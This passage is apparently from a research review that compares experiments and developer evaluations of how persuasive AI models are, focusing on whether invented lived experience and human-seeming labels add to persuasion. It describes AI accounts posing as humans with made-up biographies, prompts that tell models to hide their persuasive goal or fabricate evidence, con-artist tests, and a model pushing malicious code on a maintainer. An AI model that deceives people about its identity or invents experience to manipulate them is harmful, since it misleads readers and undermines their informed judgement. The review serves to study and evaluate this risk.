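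Readers have since become more suspicious, but not necessarily better at telling AI messages from human ones. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that in late 2023, people attributed about 22% of AI messages and 25% of human messages to an AI. The accounts on r/ChangeMyView probably passed as human more easily than Nicole did, because they commented on a forum where readers expected to meet people.

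### How much being human adds

Boissin and colleagues tested whether an AI persuades people partly because it is an AI. People might see it as impartial, or find it less embarrassing to back down in front of a machine. In the experiment, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held, and GPT-4o argued against it over two rounds of conversation. The researchers randomly varied whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or an expert, and whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, with no significant difference between participants who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to an expert.

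More people dropped out of the expert version (47.5%) than the AI version (42.7%), which could have distorted the comparison. The result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

The same pattern appears with written messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100 after people read the message. The rise was 1.04 points larger with the human label than with the AI label, but this difference could be due to chance (95% interval from −0.80 to 2.89).

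Ballot and colleagues, by contrast, found that an AI was more persuasive when labelled as a human. Their participants were Americans and Britons with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, each of whom described a conspiracy theory about the disease that they believed. Claude Sonnet 4, labelled as either an AI or a human, argued against the theory for three rounds. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 points with the human label. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so their expectations are less likely to have influenced the result.

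These three comparisons between a supposed human and an AI are easier to line up if each gap is a share of the total shift in opinion:

| Experiment | Supposed human | Share due to seeming human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Teacher | 0% | −18% to 18% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | 11% | −8% to 30% |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | 43% | 19% to 67% |

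The intervals are slightly too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the total shift. They still show that "no significant difference" is compatible with a wide range of true differences. Gallegos and colleagues could have missed a human advantage almost a third the size of the effect they found.

Whether participants believed the labels may explain part of the disagreement. Ballot and colleagues excluded the 87 people who doubted the human label, but Chen and colleagues didn't check for doubt. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who didn't believe their labels, the human advantage grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance.

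Leaving out doubters is also a problem because the people who remain may be unusually trusting. About 180 people stayed in the human-label group. If the 87 doubters had responded like people who knew they were talking to an AI, the human label's advantage would have been about 4 points instead of 6. If the conversation hadn't changed the doubters' beliefs at all, the advantage would have been less than 2 points. So claiming to be human could add very little to a campaign if many people don't believe the claim, even if it works well on those who do.

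The topic may also matter. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more wary of AI on questions about their own health, and that attitudes to chatbots may have become more negative since the earlier experiments. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

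On other questions, people may be more willing to rely on an AI than on a person. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an adviser. The participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. But the human advisers were real people who wrote their own messages, so participants may have relied on the AI more because it argued better.

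### Weak arguments under a human label

A human label seems to help bad arguments more than good ones. For Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, 505 people rated the logic of comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy, such as treating a tradition as proof that something works. Each person saw the same label on every comment. The average ratings of the fallacious comments, out of 5, were:

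| Label on the comment | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The labels did not affect ratings of sound comments. People who thought a human had taken the lead also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less critically.

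Nahar and colleagues measured how logical a comment seemed, not whether it changed minds, but their result could explain why labels had small effects in other experiments. Gallegos and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement, and corrected any factual errors by hand. Boissin and colleagues' model also relied on facts. If a human label mainly makes poor reasoning seem more logical, it would have had little effect in either experiment.

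None of the messages in these label experiments depended on the speaker's biography, either. An AI label on the sentence "I work at a domestic violence shelter" would show that the sentence was false. Gallegos and colleagues expect AI labels to reduce the persuasiveness of personal, human-sounding messages more than that of the factual ones they tested. That seems right, so their result is no reason to worry less about invented life stories.

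### Roles, parties and motives

Ballot and colleagues told different participants that the supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. The three roles worked about equally well, so in that experiment it mattered that the speaker seemed human, but the speaker's occupation didn't matter. But each role had only about 60 participants, and none of the three occupations carries much authority on COVID-19. A doctor or a virologist would have been a better test of whether roles matter.

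Matching the AI's political identity to the reader's did not clearly make its messages more persuasive, even though people tend to trust their own side. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4 write messages on vaccine mandates, election fraud and deportation using the language and beliefs of either a Democrat or a Republican, and showed them to 4,955 Americans. Compared with ordinary AI messages, those in the voice of the reader's own party were 1.2 points more persuasive when they argued for a position and 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against one, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

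Messages in the voice of the reader's own party did persuade more than those in the other party's voice in two cases, by 4.3 points for messages claiming that US elections are rigged and by 3.7 points for messages against vaccine mandates.

This experiment is a poor test of identity match, because the model never claimed to belong to a party with a phrase like "as a lifelong Republican." Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately instructed it to avoid any cue that would reveal its allegiance, and readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. The experiment shows that imitating a group's way of arguing adds little to persuasion on average.

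An AI clearly does persuade people less when it is presented as being on the opposing political side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a picture of Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT, with a politician from that party.

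| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with the picture of Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%), and the lighter one by 23%. Both also reduced persuasion compared with a notice that mentioned bias without saying which side it favoured, so people were reacting to the thought of an opponent and not just to a general caution about AI. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests they still paid attention to the arguments but were less willing to accept them.

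DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test a model that seemed to be on the participant's side. The 28% reduction in persuasion from a hostile identity doesn't imply an equal gain from a friendly one. Older research on credibility suggests the gain would be smaller, since distrusted sources usually hurt a message more than trusted ones help it.

Motives matter even more than party. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with the same chatbot, which argued from facts and evidence. Some participants saw no label, and others saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third group saw the notice and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with the AI notice, but only 6.3 with the instructions. The AI notice made little difference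 because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

This result complicates the comparison between Nicole and Claude. Both opened by giving their own view of the tuition policy, and neither revealed that it had been told to change the other person's. Both therefore had any benefit that comes from hiding the assignment, so the difference of 0.00 can't measure it. A claim of lived experience may increase that benefit. If someone says she works in a shelter, readers have an innocent explanation for her opinion and are less likely to wonder whether somebody told her to hold it. Posters on r/ChangeMyView expected people to argue with them, but presumably also expected those people to mean what they wrote.

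### After the deception comes to light

These experiments don't show whether people return to their old opinions when they learn that a persuader was fake. Gallegos and colleagues revealed who had really written the messages, and Ballot and colleagues explained their deception, but both teams did so only after their last measurements. They could easily have asked the same questions again a minute later.

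The warnings that reduced persuasion all came before the conversation. In both experiments, people who were warned argued back more. They could do so because the persuader was still there and they had not yet accepted anything. Someone who learns weeks later that a model wrote a persuasive comment has to find the objections alone, so finding out late would probably undo less persuasion than an early warning prevents. But discovering a lie about rape or abuse might provoke much more anger than a notice about training data, and the sleeper effect experiments didn't involve betrayals of that kind.

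### Having suffered the thing discussed

None of the identities above included a claim to have suffered from the problem at issue. To test the effect of such a claim, an experiment could change Nicole from a teacher into, say, a student who grew up in Texas without legal status and turned down a college place because of the fees. The same model would then make the same case with and without that history. No such experiment seems to have been published, though one may exist in a neighbouring field such as health counselling.

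The closest work is on emotional support. *Collective Voice* (2025) compares two chatbots for people with eating disorders. WellnessBot has the persona of a mentor, and RecoveryTeller has the persona of a mentor who has recovered from an eating disorder. The researchers asked participants how they felt about RecoveryTeller sharing openly invented experiences, and whether this affected their trust in the chatbot and their bond with it. The study doesn't show whether an invented sufferer changes people's opinions on a public issue, least of all when people believe the sufferer is real.

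Nicole's result can't fill this gap, because teaching second grade has little to do with college fees. Kubin and colleagues found that a relevant experience earned an opponent more respect, but an irrelevant one did not. If relevance matters as much for persuasion as it seems to for respect, an invented student without legal status could have an effect well above the 18% limit for Nicole.

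## Experiments that change what the AI says

Researchers can also change how an AI argues without changing its identity. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in three experiments, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The experiments involved 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations.

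Each participant answered three questions about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted about it with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and then answered the questions again. The 707 policies included letting the police use live facial recognition in public. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effects below are in points out of 100.

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In the other seven, they told it to act as a particular kind of canvasser. An information canvasser, for instance, was to lead with facts and research that the participant probably hadn't heard, while a deep canvasser was to draw out the participant's views before arguing.

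| Prompt | Advantage over the basic prompt, all experiments | Claims per conversation, third experiment | Advantage over the basic prompt, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2.29 | 21.8 | 2.81 |
| Free choice of all the strategies | 1.37 | 12.4 | 1.87 |
| Debate | 1.26 | 12.8 | 1.16 |
| Social norms | 0.04 | 12.0 | −0.91 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | 6.9 | −0.80 |
| Basic | – | 4.3 | – |
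| Moral reframing | −0.78 | 2.1 | −1.82 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 2.4 | −3.47 |

Conversations under the basic prompt shifted attitudes by 8.34 points, and those under the information prompt by 10.60, which is 27% more.

### A story about someone else

Hackenburg and colleagues' storytelling prompt told the model to tell someone else's story, so its result is not evidence that claiming lived experience adds nothing. They describe the strategy as sharing personal experiences, but the prompt asks for a personal story and then continues "don't make it about yourself, but instead someone you spoke to recently ONLINE". In the shelter example, the model would tell Dana's story and say that it had chatted with her. That chat would be invented too, but the model would be claiming secondhand knowledge at most.

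The rest of the prompt instructs the model to include emotional detail, work facts into the story, end hopefully and invite participants to share their own experiences.

Conversations under the storytelling prompt shifted attitudes by about 8.3 points, roughly the same as under the basic prompt, which specified no strategy. On average, storytelling was 0.02 points less persuasive (standard error 0.23, 95% confidence interval about −0.47 to 0.43), so any gain or loss was probably no more than 6% of the basic prompt's effect.

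To check that the models had followed their prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations. In each group, it rated the prompted strategy as the most prominent, but no human checked its grades. The researchers warn that AI may be worse than people at using psychological strategies. Deep canvassing had the worst result, although Kalla and Broockman's canvassers had used a similar method successfully door to door. Perhaps people don't feel listened to by software, or perhaps conversations averaging seven turns and nine minutes left the model little time to argue after listening.

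### What the number of claims explains

Information density, the number of fact-checkable claims, seems to explain much of the difference in persuasion between prompts. GPT-4o identified 466,769 such claims in about 91,000 conversations, and on a sample of messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with counts by two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

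Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, where a condition is a combination such as one model, one training method and one prompt. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition, then compared how much those predictions explained people's final attitudes with the most that differences between conditions could explain.

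The 44% is therefore a share of the differences between AI persuaders, not of the persuasive effect itself. Under the basic prompt, models averaged 1.6 to 4.3 claims per conversation, depending on the experiment. At 0.30 points each, these claims would account for 0.5 to 1.3 points of the 8.34-point effect, or up to about 16%. This estimate is rough because the first few claims may persuade more than later ones, but it suggests that much of the effect came from something other than the number of claims, such as reasons that contain no checkable claim or replies to the person's own objections.

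The researchers assigned prompts at random, but not the number of claims, so other features of the prompts could account for part of the 0.30 points. The third experiment provides some evidence of this. Three prompts each led to about 12 or 13 claims per conversation, yet one was 1.87 points more persuasive than the basic prompt and another was 0.91 points less persuasive.

The social norms prompt, which told the model to cite local support and endorsements from respected figures, was the less persuasive one. Other people's agreement is often a weak reason to hold an opinion, so argument quality may explain the poor result. The prompt also told the model to begin by "establishing shared community membership". This instruction was the closest the experiments came to testing identity match, and it did not increase persuasion.

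Participants' reports fit the idea that information matters. The prompts that made people agree most strongly that they had "learned a lot" were also the most persuasive, with a correlation of 0.90. Still, someone who has just changed their mind may be more likely to say they learned something.

### When the facts are wrong

Many of the claims were false. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each one for accuracy from 0 to 100, and 19% scored 50 or less. The information prompt made this worse, especially for the models that responded to it with the most claims. In the third experiment, the four models had these results under the information prompt:

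| Model | Claims per conversation | Share rated accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| Grok 3 | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

Grok 3 made the most claims but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made about two thirds as many. More than half of Grok's claims were inaccurate, which may have made it less persuasive. Across all the conditions in the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim went with 0.31 points more persuasion if it was accurate, but only about 0.01 points more if it was inaccurate.

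People sometimes treat the length of an argument as a sign of its strength. But if the number of claims alone had impressed participants, false claims should have worked as well as true ones. Participants may have noticed that some claims were implausible. However, models that get facts wrong may also argue badly in other ways, and this comparison can't separate the effect of false claims from the effect of those other weaknesses.

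In the second experiment, the researchers tried to test fabrication directly by telling Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Conversations under this prompt were 0.73 points less persuasive than those under the ordinary information prompt, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval −1.74 to 0.28).

The result doesn't rule out that lying helps, because permission to fabricate lowered the share of accurate claims only slightly, from about 75% to 73%. The prompt also concerned made-up evidence rather than made-up personal experience.

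### Taking the facts away

Researchers can also test how much facts matter by forbidding a model to use them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), models argued for one of the leading candidates in national elections. Before the 2025 Canadian election, some participants talked to a model with its normal instructions and others to a model that had to avoid facts and evidence.

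The normal model raised the share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, by 7.2 percentage points. The model without facts raised it by 2.5 points. Forbidding facts made no significant difference to vote choice for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in the Polish presidential election. Facts may still have mattered in those cases, because vote choice changes only when somebody switches candidate and so misses people who have merely become less sure.

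The Polish experiment also measured how likely people were to vote. Among supporters of the candidate Rafał Trzaskowski, a normal conversation in his favour raised this likelihood by 4.4 points. Forbidding the model from using facts reduced the gain by 3.6 points, though this reduction was not quite statistically significant. Preventing it from personalising its case reduced the gain by 5.2 points. Facts were therefore not clearly the most important factor in getting supporters to vote, but these estimates are imprecise.

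Costello, Pennycook and Rand report a stronger result for conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* (2025). Conversations with a model normally reduce belief in these theories, but they had little effect when the model had to argue without factual evidence.

Experiments that forbid the AI from using facts may exaggerate how much facts matter. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of newer models, point out that this restriction may make a model worse at arguing in general. For example, if a participant asks for evidence that a policy works and the model isn't allowed to give any, it will sound evasive. The model is then less persuasive because the conversation is awkward as well as because the facts are missing.

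The no-facts conditions in these experiments also didn't test whether something else could replace the facts. For example, a model that couldn't cite shelter records but could claim to have worked in a shelter might recover some of the lost effect.

### The information prompt in newer models

Chen and colleagues copied the information prompt from the *Science* experiments and compared it with a plain request to persuade. Seven models argued about in-state tuition for illegal immigrants or a higher US minimum wage in two surveys, conducted in August and November 2025 with 19,145 participants in total. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of participants who agreed with the position it argued for.

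| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **August** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| **November** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The information prompt had no overall advantage. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect by about a quarter and GPT-5's by almost half. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain, and in August they were under 1 point, which could easily be chance.

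The conflict with the *Science* result is smaller on the full five-point scale, which also includes shifts by people who didn't change sides. In August, the average shift was 0.563 with the information prompt and 0.524 with the plain prompt, a gain of about 7%. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% interval is roughly −1% to 16%, so even its upper end is well below the 27% gain in the *Science* experiments.

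One possible reason is that newer models already cite plenty of evidence without being asked, so the prompt adds less. Another is that Chen and colleagues used two familiar issues instead of 707, and people may have heard most of the relevant facts before. Neither explains why the prompt would make the AI less persuasive. GPT-5 may have replaced something effective with statistics. Under the plain prompt, it was unusually likely to suggest that people take action, such as contacting a politician, and it appealed to moral values more than under the information prompt.

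### Strategies found in the conversations

Lin and colleagues had examined a fixed list of 27 persuasion strategies. Chen and colleagues instead had one model read batches of conversations and suggest what might make some groups more persuasive than others. They merged its suggestions into ten strategies, and another model rated 4,790 conversations on each from 1 to 5.

The ten consisted of asking about the user's situation, replying to the user's own points, offering compromises, affirming the user's feelings, calling for action, treating the discussion as joint problem-solving, rebutting the user, admitting uncertainty or trade-offs, citing sources and numbers, and appealing to moral values. Personal stories were not among them.

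The models may still have told personal stories. The method compared particular models and prompts, so it could have missed a habit they all shared. But the result suggests that personal stories weren't an obvious reason why some of these models persuaded better than others.

Calls to action were most strongly correlated with changes of opinion. Each additional point on the rating for calls to action was associated with a shift of 0.379 on the five-point scale, while rebutting the user was associated with a shift of 0.334 in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and the users' reactions may well have influenced what the model said. A model is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has started to agree, and more likely to rebut someone who keeps objecting.

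Citing sources and numbers had almost no link with persuasion (0.007, 95% interval −0.013 to 0.026). This is consistent with the failure of the information prompt in the same surveys. But the use of sources and numbers was rated from 1 to 5, which is cruder than counting claims, and the rating doesn't record whether the evidence was new to the participant or supported the conclusion.

### When participants tell the stories

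In a smaller experiment, personal stories did seem to matter, but the participants, not the chatbots, told them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) assigned 266 participants to read a static statement, debate a standard chatbot or debate a chatbot that had information about them. The experiment covered 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children.

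Participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved considerably towards theirs. A change of position by either party was most likely after exchanges in which participants shared personal stories.

This correlation may arise because people who talk about themselves are more open to changing their minds. If the link is causal, though, a model could be more persuasive by getting people to share their experiences, without inventing any of its own. The storytelling prompt in the *Science* experiments already told models to invite such stories, and the canvassers in Miami also drew out voters' experiences.

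Jiang and colleagues also measured perceived persuasiveness by asking participants how persuasive the chatbot's replies were. Opinions hardly moved, so even a type of reply that participants rated highly can't have changed many minds in this study.

### Whether the success of facts rules out experience

In the *Science* experiments, the information prompt beat the storytelling prompt, but this doesn't show that invented experience adds nothing to AI persuasion, because no condition had the model claim a relevant past of its own. In the earlier notation, the experiments compare different versions of Y(1,0), an argument without standing. To measure what standing adds, researchers would also need Y(1,1), the same argument with standing.

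The participants would have been poorly suited to such a test anyway, because the consent form told them that they might be talking to an AI. Even if claimed lived experience is very persuasive, an experiment on people who suspect they are talking to an AI would probably detect little of its effect.

Good evidence can also make its author seem better qualified, as it did in the Missouri exam experiment, so the information prompt's success can't be credited to argument quality alone. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether the model had made strong arguments and whether they felt understood, but not how knowledgeable it seemed, so they can't say how much that impression contributed.

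The experiments provide evidence against the premise that invented experience accounts for most of AI's persuasive success. Models shifted attitudes by 8 to 15 points among people with good reason to think they were talking to software, so persuasion does not require a false biography.

That evidence has a small gap, because the prompts didn't forbid the models from inventing a past, and seven of the eight gave them the role of canvasser. Nobody reports how often the models claimed to have one. Because the logs are private, only Hackenburg and colleagues could find out, by labelling the conversations the way Jaidka and Ahmed labelled the Reddit comments.

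### Persuaders that pass as human

In most of the experiments that changed the label on a factual argument, the label made little difference, so facts should work about as well when people don't know that an AI is supplying them. But the 8 to 15 points are too high an estimate for forum comments, because conversations persuade more than single messages do. In the *Science* experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 6.1 points and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9, while conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively. The single messages are a closer match for the AI comments on r/ChangeMyView, which were typically about as long and had no room for 20 claims.

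The experiments also help assess one of the confounds in the Zurich study, its practice of posting the best of 16 drafts. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict changes of opinion and had it pick the most promising of 12 or 20 replies at each turn. This added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open models, but only 0.63 points to the 9.8-point average of the leading commercial ones. The Zurich team mostly used leading models, so choosing among drafts probably explains only a small part of the gap between AI and human comments. The comparison is loose because the Zurich study measured persuasion in deltas rather than points on an attitude scale, and the two teams chose replies in different ways.

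The storytelling result is the hardest to apply to a covert setting. People who expect an AI may treat its story about someone it met online as a made-up example, but readers who think a person is writing may accept it as testimony. Other readers of a forum can also challenge a false statistic, while the private conversations in these experiments had no other readers. A covert persuader therefore has a reason to present its figures as personal experience, which nobody can check. A measure of information density would count "At the shelter where I work, 40 of every 100 residents went back" as a factual claim, although a reader's only reason to believe it would be the invented job.

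## How persuasion evaluations treat invented experience

A persuasion evaluation tests how far a model can change people's beliefs or actions. Developers use these tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards before release, and governments use them to track how the risk is growing. False identities are part of that risk. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites reports that state-linked groups used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. It also describes a model that, during a cybersecurity challenge, tried to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

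Persuasion is hard to test even when models don't invent personal experience. Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (2026) argues that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. If evaluators don't record whether a model invented experience, nobody can tell later whether its score came from its arguments or from the experience it claimed.

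### Who judges and what they score

OpenAI describes its tests in system cards (safety reports that developers publish with their models), such as the *o1 System Card* (2024). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest that AISI helped run. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own tests.

| Test | Who judges | What they score | Human comparison | May the model invent a life? |
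|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, r/ChangeMyView | Outside raters | How persuasive a reply seems, from 1 to 5 | Persuasive replies from the forum | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Readers of an argument | Change in their own support for a claim | People paid to write arguments | One prompt allowed made-up facts but didn't mention experience |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | People who talk with the model | Change in their own beliefs and behaviour | None; the comparison group reads static information | No separate result for invented lives |
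| AISI and others, 2026 | People who talk with a model or a person | Change in their own attitudes, and donations | Laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers, with cash prizes | Model prompted to persuade with information |

OpenAI had its models write replies to posts from old threads and, unlike the Zurich team, posted nothing on the forum. Raters then saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and scored the reply with a custom rubric. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one. The chance was about 80–90% for GPT-4o and o1, and OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports the same range for o3-mini.

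These scores measure perceived persuasiveness. The raters hadn't written the posts and may never have held the opinions in them, so OpenAI didn't find out whether anyone changed their mind. Chen and colleagues, who compared Nicole with Claude, criticise the company for this, because how persuasive people think a message is rarely correlates with how well it persuades. The problem is especially serious for invented experience, which seems to earn respect more reliably than agreement. The supposed shelter worker's post might get a 5 from a rater for speaking from experience without changing the mind of a reader who opposes longer stays.

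OpenAI's human baseline is tougher than the Zurich team's because OpenAI picked replies that had been persuasive. But the company doesn't say whether its models could claim a personal history, how often they did, or whether the raters knew that AI had written some of the replies.

OpenAI also ran a test in which people chose the more persuasive of two political messages by different models, and two tests with no human judges. In one, MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100. In the other, MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword without arousing suspicion. MakeMePay comes closest to allowing invented experience, because a con artist can make up a life story, but its target is another model, not a person.

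Anthropic's 2024 study measured persuasion by having people rate their support for a claim, such as that colleges should not pay student athletes, before and after reading an argument for it by a person or a model. Anthropic gave its models four prompts, and the one that let them make up facts, statistics and sources produced the most persuasive arguments. This suggests that fabrication can help, though the *Science* experiments found no such gain when Llama 3.1 was told to make up evidence. Anthropic does not mention giving the human writers the same permission.

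Chen and colleagues found two other weaknesses in the study. Duplicate participants were much more common among readers of human arguments than among readers of AI arguments. Anthropic also compared human and AI arguments across all claims instead of within each claim, so differences between claims could have biased the result.

In Google DeepMind's tests, about 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. In some conversations, the researchers had told the model to manipulate the participants. The tests can show that a model changes beliefs, but they can't show that it does so better than a person could because they included no human persuaders for comparison.

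Hackenburg and colleagues used the strongest human baselines. They asked people in the UK to rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and compared the change with that in a group who chatted about a neutral topic. AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

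### Persuasion in safety frameworks

OpenAI once used its persuasion tests to rate models under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tracks and the safeguards they require. It rated o1 and o3-mini "medium" for persuasion because they wrote about as persuasively as people but did not beat top human writers.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, but doesn't identify which of these conditions persuasion fails. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These steps may prevent harm, but they don't require anyone to measure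 how persuasive a new model is. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI still uses the framework, and in September 2026 applied it to class the hacking ability of its GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven things OpenAI considers most important about the safety of the launch, and persuasion is not among them.

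Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, so a model that becomes good enough at it could require extra safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published two months earlier, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework no longer covers persuasion.

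The voluntary code calls for developers to match the efforts that realistic misusers would make to draw out a model's abilities, though it doesn't prescribe a particular persuasion test or a rule about invented biographies. A realistic misuser would let the model lie about who it is, as the Zurich team did, so a test that prevents or discourages such lies seems to fall short of the code.

### When only the model can invent a past

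Willison objected that the Zurich study compared liars with mostly honest people. The same objection applies to any evaluation in which only the model may invent personal experience. The model's score then includes any persuasive effect of the invented experience, and evaluators may attribute that effect to its arguments.

A small bonus could matter in OpenAI's test. Suppose that ratings of human and AI replies follow bell curves of equal width, and that the AI average is *d* standard deviations higher. The chance that a random AI reply outscores a random human one is then:

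P = Φ(*d* / √2)

Based on a standard bell curve, if invented experience added 0.25 standard deviations to the AI ratings, it would raise a model's score from 85% to 89%, or from 93% to 95%. OpenAI treated results above 95% as clearly superhuman. An effect of this size would not explain why models scored 80–90%, but it could determine whether a slightly better model passed 95%.

The true benefit of inventing experience could be smaller. People on r/ChangeMyView choose which posts to answer, and many presumably choose subjects they have lived through, so the human replies in OpenAI's evaluation must include plenty of real experience. Invented experience is a bigger problem when researchers assign the subject, because a debater who has to argue about ten policies is unlikely to have personal experience of them all.

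Invented experience probably didn't give the AI its lead over the debaters, though. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers made it write at a human pace and in messages of about 51 words instead of almost 300, its lead fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

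The advantage shrank under the length limit, as it would if it came from the amount of information. If it had come mainly from invented jobs, it should have survived, because "I work in a shelter" takes only five words. The limit would also have cut longer life stories, so the result is stronger evidence against brief claims of standing as the explanation than against elaborate ones.

### A quiz in which both sides could mislead

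A fairer comparison would give human persuaders the same freedom to deceive as the model, and a reason to use it. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. Americans took a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The most persuasive humans and the most accurate quiz takers won £10 bonuses, twice the basic fee.

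Some questions were true-or-false trivia, and some asked for forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a given day. Others paired a right answer with an invented one, such as Port Vila and Port Alba for the capital of Vanuatu. Even on a question like this, a persuader could claim lived experience by saying they had been to Port Alba.

| Persuader's goal | Answers that matched the goal, with AI | Answers that matched the goal, with a human | AI's lead (95% interval) |
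|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8) |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human was trying to mislead them and to 55.1% when the AI was.

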